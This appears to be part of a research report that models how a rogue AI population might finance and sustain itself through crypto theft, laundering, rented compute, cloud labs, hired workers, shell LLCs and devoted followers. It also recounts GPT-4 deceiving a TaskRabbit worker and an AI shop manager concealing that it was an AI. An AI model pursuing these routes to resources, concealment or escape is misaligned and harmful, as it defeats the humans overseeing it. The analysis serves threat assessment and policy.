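Averages are a poor guide to what a population of thieves would earn. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collected 541 real thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pay it out automatically. The median theft brought in $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million because one theft of $513 million made up almost half of the total. The median theft would cover 18 days of running costs for the 463 copies at the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, and the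 mean theft would cover two years.

### Can AI systems find the flaws?

Smart contracts are a convenient way to test whether AI systems can steal, because researchers can replay a theft on a private copy of the blockchain and count the money taken. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a December 2025 study with Anthropic, using 405 contracts robbed between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorised answers, they looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced working attacks on 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million in simulated money.

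The study reports that simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. Another year at that pace would bring the total to nearly $3 billion, close to the value of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to level off. Two contracts provided 92% of the $4.6 million, so the trend depends heavily on when models became able to exploit those two. The takings from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held, and hardly at all on how complex it was.

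Xiao and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, worth a total of $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. At that rate, a population would have to examine about 130 million contracts a year to earn $10 million, but only 2,849 contracts launched over six months met the study's conditions. If the search had cost a third as much, the profit would still have been only about $2,500. Others were also after these small sums. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money in one contract, and a thief drained about $1,000 from the other four days after the AI found the flaw.

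In *CyberChainBench*, published in June 2026, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money from 200 contracts at $2.39 per attempt. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which a rogue population could run for itself, took $44.7 million at 37 cents per attempt. However, every contract had a flaw that thieves had already used, and the researchers told the agents what kind it was and which part of the program contained it. When agents had to work this out themselves, the best got it right 37.5% of the time. On that task, Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% for thefts before 2025 and 20.9% for later ones, which were less likely to be in its training data.

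*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports much worse results from March. Five agents had six hours per contract to rob 22 contracts from real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on curated problems. *CyberChainBench* gave its agents hints, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies, and its models may also have been better. The studies suggest that AI systems can cheaply turn a known flaw into money, but the evidence that they can find valuable unknown flaws is limited to exploits worth $3,694. All of these models are older than the ones on sale in November 2026, so the figures probably understate what the best agents can do now.

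The three studies also don't test for patient deception of particular people, which a billion-dollar theft seems to require. The tracing company TRM Labs found that compromised infrastructure and operations, as opposed to flaws in contracts, accounted for about 15% of incidents in the first half of 2026 but 76% of losses, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). At Bybit, the thieves deceived the people who approved transfers rather than breaking the contract that held the money, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. Binance says that its attackers started with a fake job interview for one engineer and worked for months, using AI among other tools, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. Smart contracts can hold large sums too, and a thief took more than $120 million from one called Balancer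 in November 2025.

### Stolen coins are hard to spend

Every transfer on a public blockchain is visible, so investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address and exchanges can refuse to accept them. Stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar's value, are riskier still for a thief because their issuer can freeze them. Tether, one of the two biggest issuers, says it froze more than $1.5 billion from the Binance theft within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* puts the total that companies froze or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what was stolen.

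Little of the frozen money has gone back to Binance. Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, reports a first return of $27.8 million in early December, about 1% of the frozen amount. Some issuers want a court order before they release anything. The thief can't spend frozen money, whether or not the victim gets it back.

No company can freeze ether, the currency that made up most of what was stolen from Bybit. The thieves converted 86% of it to bitcoin within a month, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. Segye Ilbo's *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루* reports that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced about $900 million in ether that flowed into five Binance accounts over roughly ten days. The consortium believes the ether came from Bybit. Binance replied that it has no technical means of blocking incoming deposits.

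Turning bitcoin into ordinary money takes longer. According to *Chainalysis Report 2025*, stolen funds usually take about 45 days to pass through the whole process, which ends with specialised payment services and private dealers. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes proceeds moving through organised crime, human intermediaries and cash.

AI agents could easily do the clerical part of this work. The Binance thieves used more than 20,000 wallets and made at least 65,000 transfers in the first week, or about six a minute, which a simple program could manage. There is also plenty of laundering capacity. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, so the Bybit haul was less than 2% of one year's business. The harder part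 would be finding people willing to pay out dollars and making sure that they did, because a launderer who kept the money would have less to fear from a group of programs than from a government's hackers.

Conversion also costs money. Thieves were paying about 14 times the normal fees to move their coins in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto criminals now pay 14x higher fees to evade detection, Chainalysis reports* (2025). Even at $50 each, the 65,000 transfers after the Binance theft would have cost only about $3 million. Launderers' commissions are probably a much larger expense, but launderers don't publish their rates. Coins can also lose value while the thief waits to sell. Ether fell 26.7% in the month after the Bybit theft, although Frances thinks such changes mostly follow the wider market.

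### What the money would buy

The table shows how many years of steady criminal income each theft would equal if the thief lost half of the haul to commissions, seizures and falling prices. For Binance, where the frozen amount is known, the calculation halves what remained after the freeze.

| Theft | Years at $10 million a year | Years at $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit, $1.5 billion stolen | 150 | 15 |
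| Bybit, after losing half | 75 | 7.5 |
| Binance, $6.3 billion stolen | 630 | 63 |
| Binance, after the freeze and losing half of the rest | about 170 | about 17 |

After conversion, the Bybit money would come to $750 million, enough to rent about 34,000 GPUs for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. At ten copies per GPU, they could run 340,000 copies. The money would not quite pay for a final training run the size of Grok 4's. The $1.7 billion left from Binance would pay for that run, but for less than half of the whole project, which includes the earlier research.

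Getting 34,000 GPUs is also much harder than paying for them. They would fill about 4,300 servers, each drawing around 10 kilowatts, so they would need a building with more than 40 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. Providers usually negotiate clusters of that size with a named company, often months before the machines are available, because other customers have already reserved much of the supply. Chip sellers have to ask who the buyer is and where the chips will go, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips.

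A population could instead rent small numbers of GPUs from many providers, some of which accept cryptocurrency. If it could add 500 a month without attracting scrutiny, it would spend only about $71 million in the first year, and the $750 million would last more than three years. But it would still have 6,000 GPUs after a year, enough for 60,000 copies. Identity checks and limited supply would therefore slow the population's spending without making the theft harmless, and they would give investigators more time to find the unspent coins.

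### Would the theft give the thief away?

A theft on this scale also leads governments to look for the thief. The FBI named a suspect in the Binance case within two days and was working with the Secret Service and the tax authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi then issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, and that Binance prepared a list of 26,000 wallet addresses to share with its partners. A population that had grown quietly for a year would lose much of its secrecy if investigators connected it to such a theft.

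North Korea's record suggests that this attention does not stop a determined thief. TRM Labs estimates that the country's hackers have stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, about $9.1 billion of it in five thefts. If the FBI is right, they carried out the Binance theft 20 months after it publicly blamed them for the Bybit theft. But North Korea can shelter its hackers on its own territory, while a rogue population would have to run on machines in countries whose police can seize them. In November 2026, the US Justice Department seized cloud servers that supported a separate North Korean operation, which had stolen more than $400 million over 18 months.

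Investigators might also notice the theft without identifying the thief. After two record thefts that the FBI blamed on North Korea, officials would probably suspect North Korea of a third, which would help the copies. Even in the Binance case, President Trump publicly doubted the FBI's conclusion, according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The population would be at most risk when it paid for computing power, because investigators could follow the payment from the stolen coins to the servers. Paying through a human launderer would make the link harder to find.

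A population could avoid most of this attention by stealing less. Frances counts 320 thefts in 2026 up to October besides the five largest, and they averaged about $3.4 million. If half were lost in conversion, one theft of that size would pay for about 770 copies to run for a year, well above the critical size in the worked example. The typical theft is much smaller than the average, so a population might need several. But *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (The Block, 2026) reports that the security company Blockaid counted more verified attacks in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it expects more attacks involving AI. Among hundreds of thefts a year, one by a rogue population would be easy to overlook.

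## What physical work could it order from strangers?

A rogue population could rent servers with stolen money, but people would still have to power, cool and repair them. On the middle estimate used earlier, $100 million a year runs about 46,000 copies on some 570 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, those servers draw 5.7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 5,000 American homes. While the population pays its bills, the provider's staff do the physical work without knowing who the customer is. If governments ordered providers to cut the population off, it would need its own electricity. Diesel generators supplying 5.7 megawatts would burn roughly 37,000 litres a day, or about one full tanker truck, which someone would have to deliver.

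A population could keep running longer without hardware repairs than without electricity. If 5% of its servers failed each year and nobody repaired them, about 60% would still be working after ten years. A power cut would stop them all once the batteries ran down.

A population would also need a way to act physically to do most kinds of harm outside computers. It could hijack machines connected to the internet or rely on people who knowingly side with it. It could also place orders like any other customer, and many businesses now accept orders from people they never meet.

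### Laboratories that take orders online

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who may never visit it. The customer sends instructions over the internet, robots move the liquids and operate the instruments, and the customer receives the data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described an early example, a Silicon Valley company called Transcriptic. Its robots worked in transparent enclosures about the size of a parking space, each containing around 20 devices. The company had 40 employees, so people still staffed the laboratory.

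In February 2026, OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 took the customer's place. GPT-5 designed experiments, Ginkgo's machines carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The aim was to make protein more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses the working parts of cells without keeping the cells alive. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram fell 40% below the previous best and that each litre yielded 27% more protein.

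The result is good evidence that a model can direct useful laboratory work remotely, but the task was well suited to this approach. The protein was a standard one that glows, so a machine could measure success by brightness, and a bad recipe wasted only a small amount of liquid. People still handled the reagents. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. Ginkgo also knew its customer and had helped connect the model to its equipment, whereas a rogue population would be an unknown customer, limited to the services the laboratory normally offers.

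CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that most cloud laboratories screen orders for malicious activity, but some do not. It warned that these laboratories could let people outsource some of the expertise that has been a barrier to dangerous biology. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that cloud laboratories also make export controls harder to apply. These controls mostly cover goods and technology that cross a border, and it isn't obvious how they should apply to a foreign customer who sends instructions and gets back a table of measurements.

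A cloud laboratory can only do work that its instruments are set up for. It usually keeps the physical samples unless the customer arranges shipping, which gives the provider another chance to ask who the customer is.

### DNA made to order

Biologists routinely buy DNA by sending a company the sequence they want as text. The company makes the molecules and mails them. Because some sequences come from dangerous viruses and bacteria, careful companies compare each order with the sequences of known threats and check whether the buyer is a real institution with a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Many of the largest companies do this voluntarily under a shared industry standard.

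Government rules have been patchy. In 2024, the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen orders, but it placed no duty on private buyers without that funding. In May 2025, an executive order called for a revised version. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

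The customer check matters more for a rogue population than for most buyers, because a group of AI systems has no university or employer to vouch for it. But the check only works if every seller applies it. Someone with laboratory skill would also have to turn the DNA into a living organism, and do still more work to make a weapon. That skilled work is much harder to buy than the DNA.

### Parts, deliveries and robots

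Other services are less sensitive, and their providers ask fewer questions:

| Service | Who runs it | Usual checks on customers | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-to-order metal and plastic parts | Online machine shops such as Xometry | Payment, plus export-control checks on sensitive designs | Install the parts or notice that the design was wrong |
| Circuit boards | Factories such as JLCPCB in China | Payment and a delivery address | Make the advanced chips that AI models need |
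| Couriers and delivery drones | Companies such as Uber and Wing | An account, payment and a ban on dangerous goods | Do anything with the package after delivery; drones carry only a few kilograms |
| Robot fleets | Warehouse operators and robot makers | A contract, often after engineers have visited the site | Work in places where nobody has set them up |

A population posing as a small engineering firm could probably buy parts, circuit boards and deliveries easily, since the suppliers handle thousands of small orders a day. Robot fleets suit it less well, because most of them move goods around warehouses designed for them, and the operator's staff charge them, repair them and free them when they get stuck.

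None of these services finishes a job alone. For the foreseeable future, a population that ordered a generator's parts from five suppliers would still need a person to open the boxes, put the machine together and find the fault if it didn't start.

### Hiring people

The best-known early case of an AI system using a hired person comes from a 2023 test of GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether it could gather resources. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. However, the researchers had provided the account and carried out steps that the model couldn't do itself, so the test was stronger evidence that GPT-4 could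 invent a plausible lie than that it could hire anyone.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 law paper, argues that an agent that hires a person gains all of that person's physical abilities. It can have the person drive a car, move an object or approach a stranger face to face. No other service offers nearly as wide a range of abilities. Unlike a drone, the worker can also improvise when the instructions turn out to be wrong.

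RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI systems to hire people for physical work, opened in February 2026. Software can post tasks directly, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves the work. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that workers send proof, such as photos, and that customers can pay through cryptocurrency wallets. An AI system with no bank account could therefore pay in principle.

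RentAHuman has attracted far more publicity than business. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, its founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user per month. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports 776,000 sign-ups by July, and RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Its homepage doesn't list the number of completed tasks.

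*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings on 20 February, when the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". That larger figure matched the total number of workers sought across the 303 listings. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, but the study's breakdown shows only 295 places filled, about 2%. (One sentence in the study gives 295 as the number of filled listings, which is inconsistent with the 168 listings still open.) Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled.

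By the end of May, RentAHuman had more listings but hardly looked busy. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and judged that 779 were real tasks. Customers had already cancelled more than half of these. Only 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and those accounts used 20 names. Two competing marketplaces had one listing between them.

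It is unclear how many of these tasks AI systems ordered. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, but the site labelled all of their posters as human. The channel is not proof either way, because a person can use one meant for software and an AI system can operate an ordinary web page.

Workers' experiences also suggest little real trade. In The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, a WIRED reporter offered to work for five dollars an hour, and no bot contacted him. He then applied for tasks and earned nothing in two days, although one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours about delivering flowers. A researcher on the February study completed a small task as a test, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

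These figures show that AI agents had little use for hired people in early 2026, but they don't show that people would be hard to hire. The site had about a thousand sign-ups for each real task in the May listings. Many of those people may have registered out of curiosity or live far from the work. Still, a population with money and well-defined errands would probably find people to do them. YeckehZaare found that 54 of the 72 tasks labelled as coming from agents or bots needed somebody to act in the physical world, 30 of them as research fieldwork.

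A population could also hire through ordinary job sites. In April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent called Luna open a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000. Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time employees, but it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

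Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, helped with permits and legally employ the staff, so Luna never had to persuade a landlord or a payroll company to deal with it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote the start-up, which is a reason to discount the more impressive claims about it. But even on a sceptical reading, a model from early 2026 recruited two strangers and directed their work for months, though with lapses that would embarrass a human manager.

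Human labour would take up a large part of a population's budget. At $25 an hour, hiring a person for an hour costs as much as running a copy for 100 hours. An income of $100 million a year could pay for either 46,000 copies or about 2,000 full-time workers.

### Ordering a task and controlling a supply chain

A customer can order a task without knowing where the tools and materials come from, but only while someone is willing to sell the service. Controlling a supply chain means being able to get more fuel, parts and chips even when the usual sellers refuse.

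With a modest income, a rogue population could hire people for almost any ordinary task, but it could not control the supply chain for its own hardware. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories whose owners spend tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment, and those factories depend on machines from a handful of specialised companies. An income of $1 billion a year, about the most that ordinary crime could bring in, would not pay for one such factory.

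Whether this matters depends on which part of the danger threshold is at issue. For humans to be unable to remove a population, it has to survive their attempts to cut off its power, money and machines. A large population would need something close to its own supply chain to do that, unless its suppliers had reasons to keep serving it. The 46,000 copies would need about 28 megawatts of solar panels, plus batteries, to replace the grid in a sunny place. The panels would cover tens of hectares, and any government looking for them would see them.

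Small populations need much less. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, the critical population of 463 copies would run on about six servers drawing 58 kilowatts. Roughly 290 kilowatts of solar panels could supply them, about as much as a large farm might have on its barns. Ordering tasks from strangers would be enough to set this up. Such a population might last for years on ageing hardware, but it would need an internet connection to affect anything outside.

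A population of rogue AIs wouldn't need a supply chain to cause a catastrophe if a few tasks were enough. Biology is the main concern, because a disease spreads without further help from whoever released it. For most other kinds of physical harm, the damage would be roughly proportional to the number of people and machines the population could pay for. The checks on DNA companies and laboratories therefore matter far more than the size of those businesses would suggest.

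### Would bought services be enough?

One reason to think strangers would do physical work for a rogue AI population is that designs, parts, deliveries, experiments and labour are all already for sale online. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a worker sees a task's description but not its purpose. Copies of the AI can also plan and follow up around the clock. If a worker failed to turn up, the population could hire another for a median price of $25.

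Hiring several workers for each errand can compensate for unreliable help. Suppose a plan needs ten errands in a row and each worker succeeds 80% of the time. The plan succeeds only 11% of the time with one worker per errand, 66% with two, and 92% with three. At $25 per job, using three workers per errand would cost $750.

This calculation assumes that the population can tell which worker succeeded. It usually can if the errand is to photograph a shopfront or deliver a parcel, but often can't if the work depends on tacit skill, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. A novice in a laboratory may follow every written step, get no result and be unable to say why. Hiring three novices doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, and the population would learn about the mistake only through their descriptions.

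The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment avoided this problem because robots did the handling consistently and instruments reported the results. Better automation would therefore weaken the argument from tacit skill, at least for work that robots can do. Luna's shop weakens it less, because most adults already know how to serve customers. A population could hire experts, but they cost more, are scarcer, and are more likely to recognise a dangerous request.

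Slow deliveries also help defenders, because they give each supplier and worker time to ask a question or report something odd. In the Palisade test, an AI system spread from Canada to three other countries in under three hours, but ten consecutive physical steps of five days each would take about seven weeks, and a mistake at the ninth could mean waiting for new materials. Each round of trial and error would also leave more records with strangers.

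Bought services seem to be enough today for simple work, such as moving objects, setting up equipment and running a small site. The evidence that they are enough for difficult and dangerous work is weak, and nobody has shown an AI system completing a long physical project through strangers who didn't know they were working for it. AI systems will probably manage such projects first where instruments can check the result, such as in laboratories.

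Policy could therefore concentrate on a small number of sellers. Governments could require every DNA company and cloud laboratory to verify its customers, so that a buyer whom one company refuses can't go to a less careful one. Marketplaces for human labour could start with simpler checks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 February listings as suspicious, with one false positive, and found no sign that RentAHuman was applying even basic checks like these. Workers also lack a reliable way to tell whether a customer is a person. Reliable labels would let them refuse AI customers, but labels that rely on customers' honesty would not stop a population that wanted to pass for human.

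## What would companies and human allies add?

A population with a company would not need to pass for human, because suppliers and job applicants routinely deal with firms whose owners they never meet. They want to see an invoice or a payslip. A company could also make people depend on the population, so that removing the population would hurt them too.

### What a company can do

A company can open a bank account, sign a lease, own servers, employ staff and sue a customer who doesn't pay, because the law treats it as a person for most business purposes. Software can do none of this in its own name. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agency law, the rules about acting on someone else's behalf, recognises only persons as agents or as the principals they act for. If an AI system with no human behind it rents a building, it is unclear whether anyone is legally the tenant.

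If the same system signs for a company, the company becomes the tenant and holds a lease that a court will enforce. The company also has a right to a hearing. A government that wants to seize a company's building normally has to justify the seizure to a judge, while a cloud provider can close an anonymous customer's account in minutes. In the United States, a company can argue its case only through a licensed lawyer, so a population would need at least one human lawyer to use this right.

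### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks a company can exist without the human owners it would normally have. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) starts from the fact that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account without a bank, and proposes the zero-member LLC as a legal form for such software.

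Bayern's scheme uses a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC, called members, set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. In the scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The person transfers money and equipment to the LLC and then resigns. The LLC still has its property and is still a legal person, but it has no members, and the software controls it without being a legal person itself.

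The resignation is the weakest step in Bayern's argument. Under the uniform act on which many American states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The argument works only if the operating agreement can override this rule. The act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and this one is not among them, which supports his reading.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that it runs against what legislators intended, because the law tolerates an LLC without members for a short time so that somebody can rescue the business or wind it up. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern responds to critics who expect courts to block the scheme because it is too far outside legal experience, because judges will fear robots, or because law exists to promote human rights.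 He also asks how a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who, under its operating agreement, can act only if they all agree.

Bayern seems to read the text more accurately, but Scherer may well be better at predicting how a judge would rule. No court appears to have settled the question. It matters little to a rogue population, though, because the population could use an LLC with one cooperative human member who never interferes. LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in 2018 that legal scholars agree anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation.

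In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) warns about companies and other legal bodies that have no human controller. LoPucki expects these entities to prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. That is probably because prison is the main deterrent there, and an algorithm can't be imprisoned. According to the paper's abstract, a company would also give an algorithm an identity it could use to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing what it is.

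LoPucki doubts that a ban would work, because states and countries compete to register companies, and a company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction. Bayern agrees that prevention would be hard. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive state could be enough for the whole country. Bayern adds that organisers have too many legal routes to the same result for regulators to close them all (*A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*, Cambridge University Press, 2021).

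*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Because AI systems are otherwise hard to tell apart, the A-corp would give courts a fixed unit to hold responsible. This would make cooperative AI systems easier to trace, but a rogue population could choose not to register.

### Where the law stands in 2026

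Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI systems. These laws do little against Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is the LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Delaware already requires the directors of a corporation to be human but has no such rule for the managers of an LLC.

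Ownership-disclosure rules matter more, because they force companies to name the people who own them. In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their real owners to the US Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. Britain, by contrast, has required company directors and major owners to verify their identities since November 2025.

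Banks are a bigger obstacle than company registries. An American bank that opens an account for a company has to identify its main owners and at least one person who controls it. A company without members would struggle to name anybody. The AIs could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but many landlords, tax offices and payroll services expect ordinary money. In practice, a population would need either a human willing to lend it a name or a false identity good enough to pass the bank's checks.

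### How well do AI systems run a business?

A rogue population would gain little from a company it couldn't run. The best evidence on whether AI systems can run one comes from Andon Labs, the start-up behind Luna's shop, and from its earlier work with Anthropic on Project Vend.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in the project's first phase in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it handled money badly and the shop made a loss. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

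For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

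Anthropic's staff could still fool the agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract for onion futures, which American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. They also accepted a false claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee was now the chief executive. Friendly colleagues did this for fun, but a rogue company would face fraudsters, and an investigator could use the same weakness to obtain its records or money.

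Luna's shop had more money at stake, with rent of $7,500 a month. After about five months, just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna had sold about $20,000 of goods, and its use of Claude had cost about the same. These figures imply total spending of about $60,000. Rent and AI would account for about $57,500 of that, leaving only $2,500 for stock and five months of wages, so the balance probably leaves out some costs. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a larger loss of $62,000 after four months.

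A population that ran its own copies could avoid most of the AI bill. At 25 cents an hour, running one copy around the clock for five months costs about $900, though the model would be weaker than a frontier one. The other problems would remain. Luna priced a $25 book at $48. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that two doctors spent about two weeks trying to buy mugs from the shop, and the mugs arrived broken.

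The results are improving, at least in simpler businesses. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* traces the progress on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Every model failed in late 2024, but Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in May 2025. By the end of that year, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit. The shop and a café in Stockholm lost money at first because of rent and wages, but newer models did better. Willison (2026) recounts that in the café's first week, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

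In September 2026, Andon Labs opened its software to other people under the name Pion. A human sets the strategy, and a lead agent gives tasks to models with access to email, telephones, browsers and bank accounts. The projects were still losing money at launch, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Even the profitable machines earn very little compared with what a population would need. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven vending machines. At a profit margin of 10%, the 463 copies in Crawley and Tanaka's example would need $10 million in annual sales to cover their costs of $1 million a year, about 700 times what the seven machines sold. Online work has no rent and could grow faster, but there is less public evidence about how well AI systems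 do it without a human in charge. As of 2026, a population could use lawful business more effectively to hide its income than to earn it.

### Unwitting staff and paid accomplices

Unwitting staff are the easiest allies to find. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, reasoning that disclosure would "confuse candidates" and put off good ones. The café's lead agent also posted job listings, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Regular employees are more useful to a population than people it hires for one errand, because they learn the business and correct the AIs' mistakes. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one of Luna's employees told the New York Times.

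But employees also have rights. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the staff watched for it, etailment reports. Luna also posted one worker's salary in a channel that the others could read. If Andon Labs weren't behind Luna, workers would complain about such mistakes, and officials would then ask who the employer was. Staff who don't know they are working for a rogue AI are also likely to leave or call the police when they find out.

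Paid accomplices either know they are helping rogue AI systems or choose not to ask. They could sign as a company's director, hold its bank account or look after its servers. People already sell similar help to human clients. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. She kept laptops in her home so that employers would think the workers were in the United States. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

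The case shows that people will do this work for clients who are hiding their identity, and that it tends to end in prosecution. Prosecutors can offer each accomplice a lighter sentence for testifying. Suppose a population used 200 companies, each with its own accomplice, and each accomplice had a 2% chance per year of getting caught or talking. The chance that all 200 stayed hidden for a year would be under 2%. The damage would depend on how much each accomplice knew. Someone who knew of only one company could expose only that one, unless its bank records led to the others.

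### Devoted followers

Some people might help a population because they believe in it. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on LessWrong, collects accounts of people who came to believe that a conscious persona had awakened in their chatbot. Some began working on its behalf by posting prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, building websites and forums, and campaigning for AI rights. They spread the personas without copying any model weights. Because the essay relies on what people posted online, it can't show how many people were involved. It also doesn't settle whether the personas were in any sense trying to spread or users simply enjoyed spreading them.

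Attachment to AI systems is common enough to affect a company's decisions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, though OpenAI could have switched it off at any time.

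Few of these users would break the law for a chatbot. But if one in a thousand of the million users were willing to host a server or sign a form, that would be about a thousand people, far more than a few hundred copies would need.

Could an AI system recruit such people deliberately? The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford with 6,923 participants in four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, people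 could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

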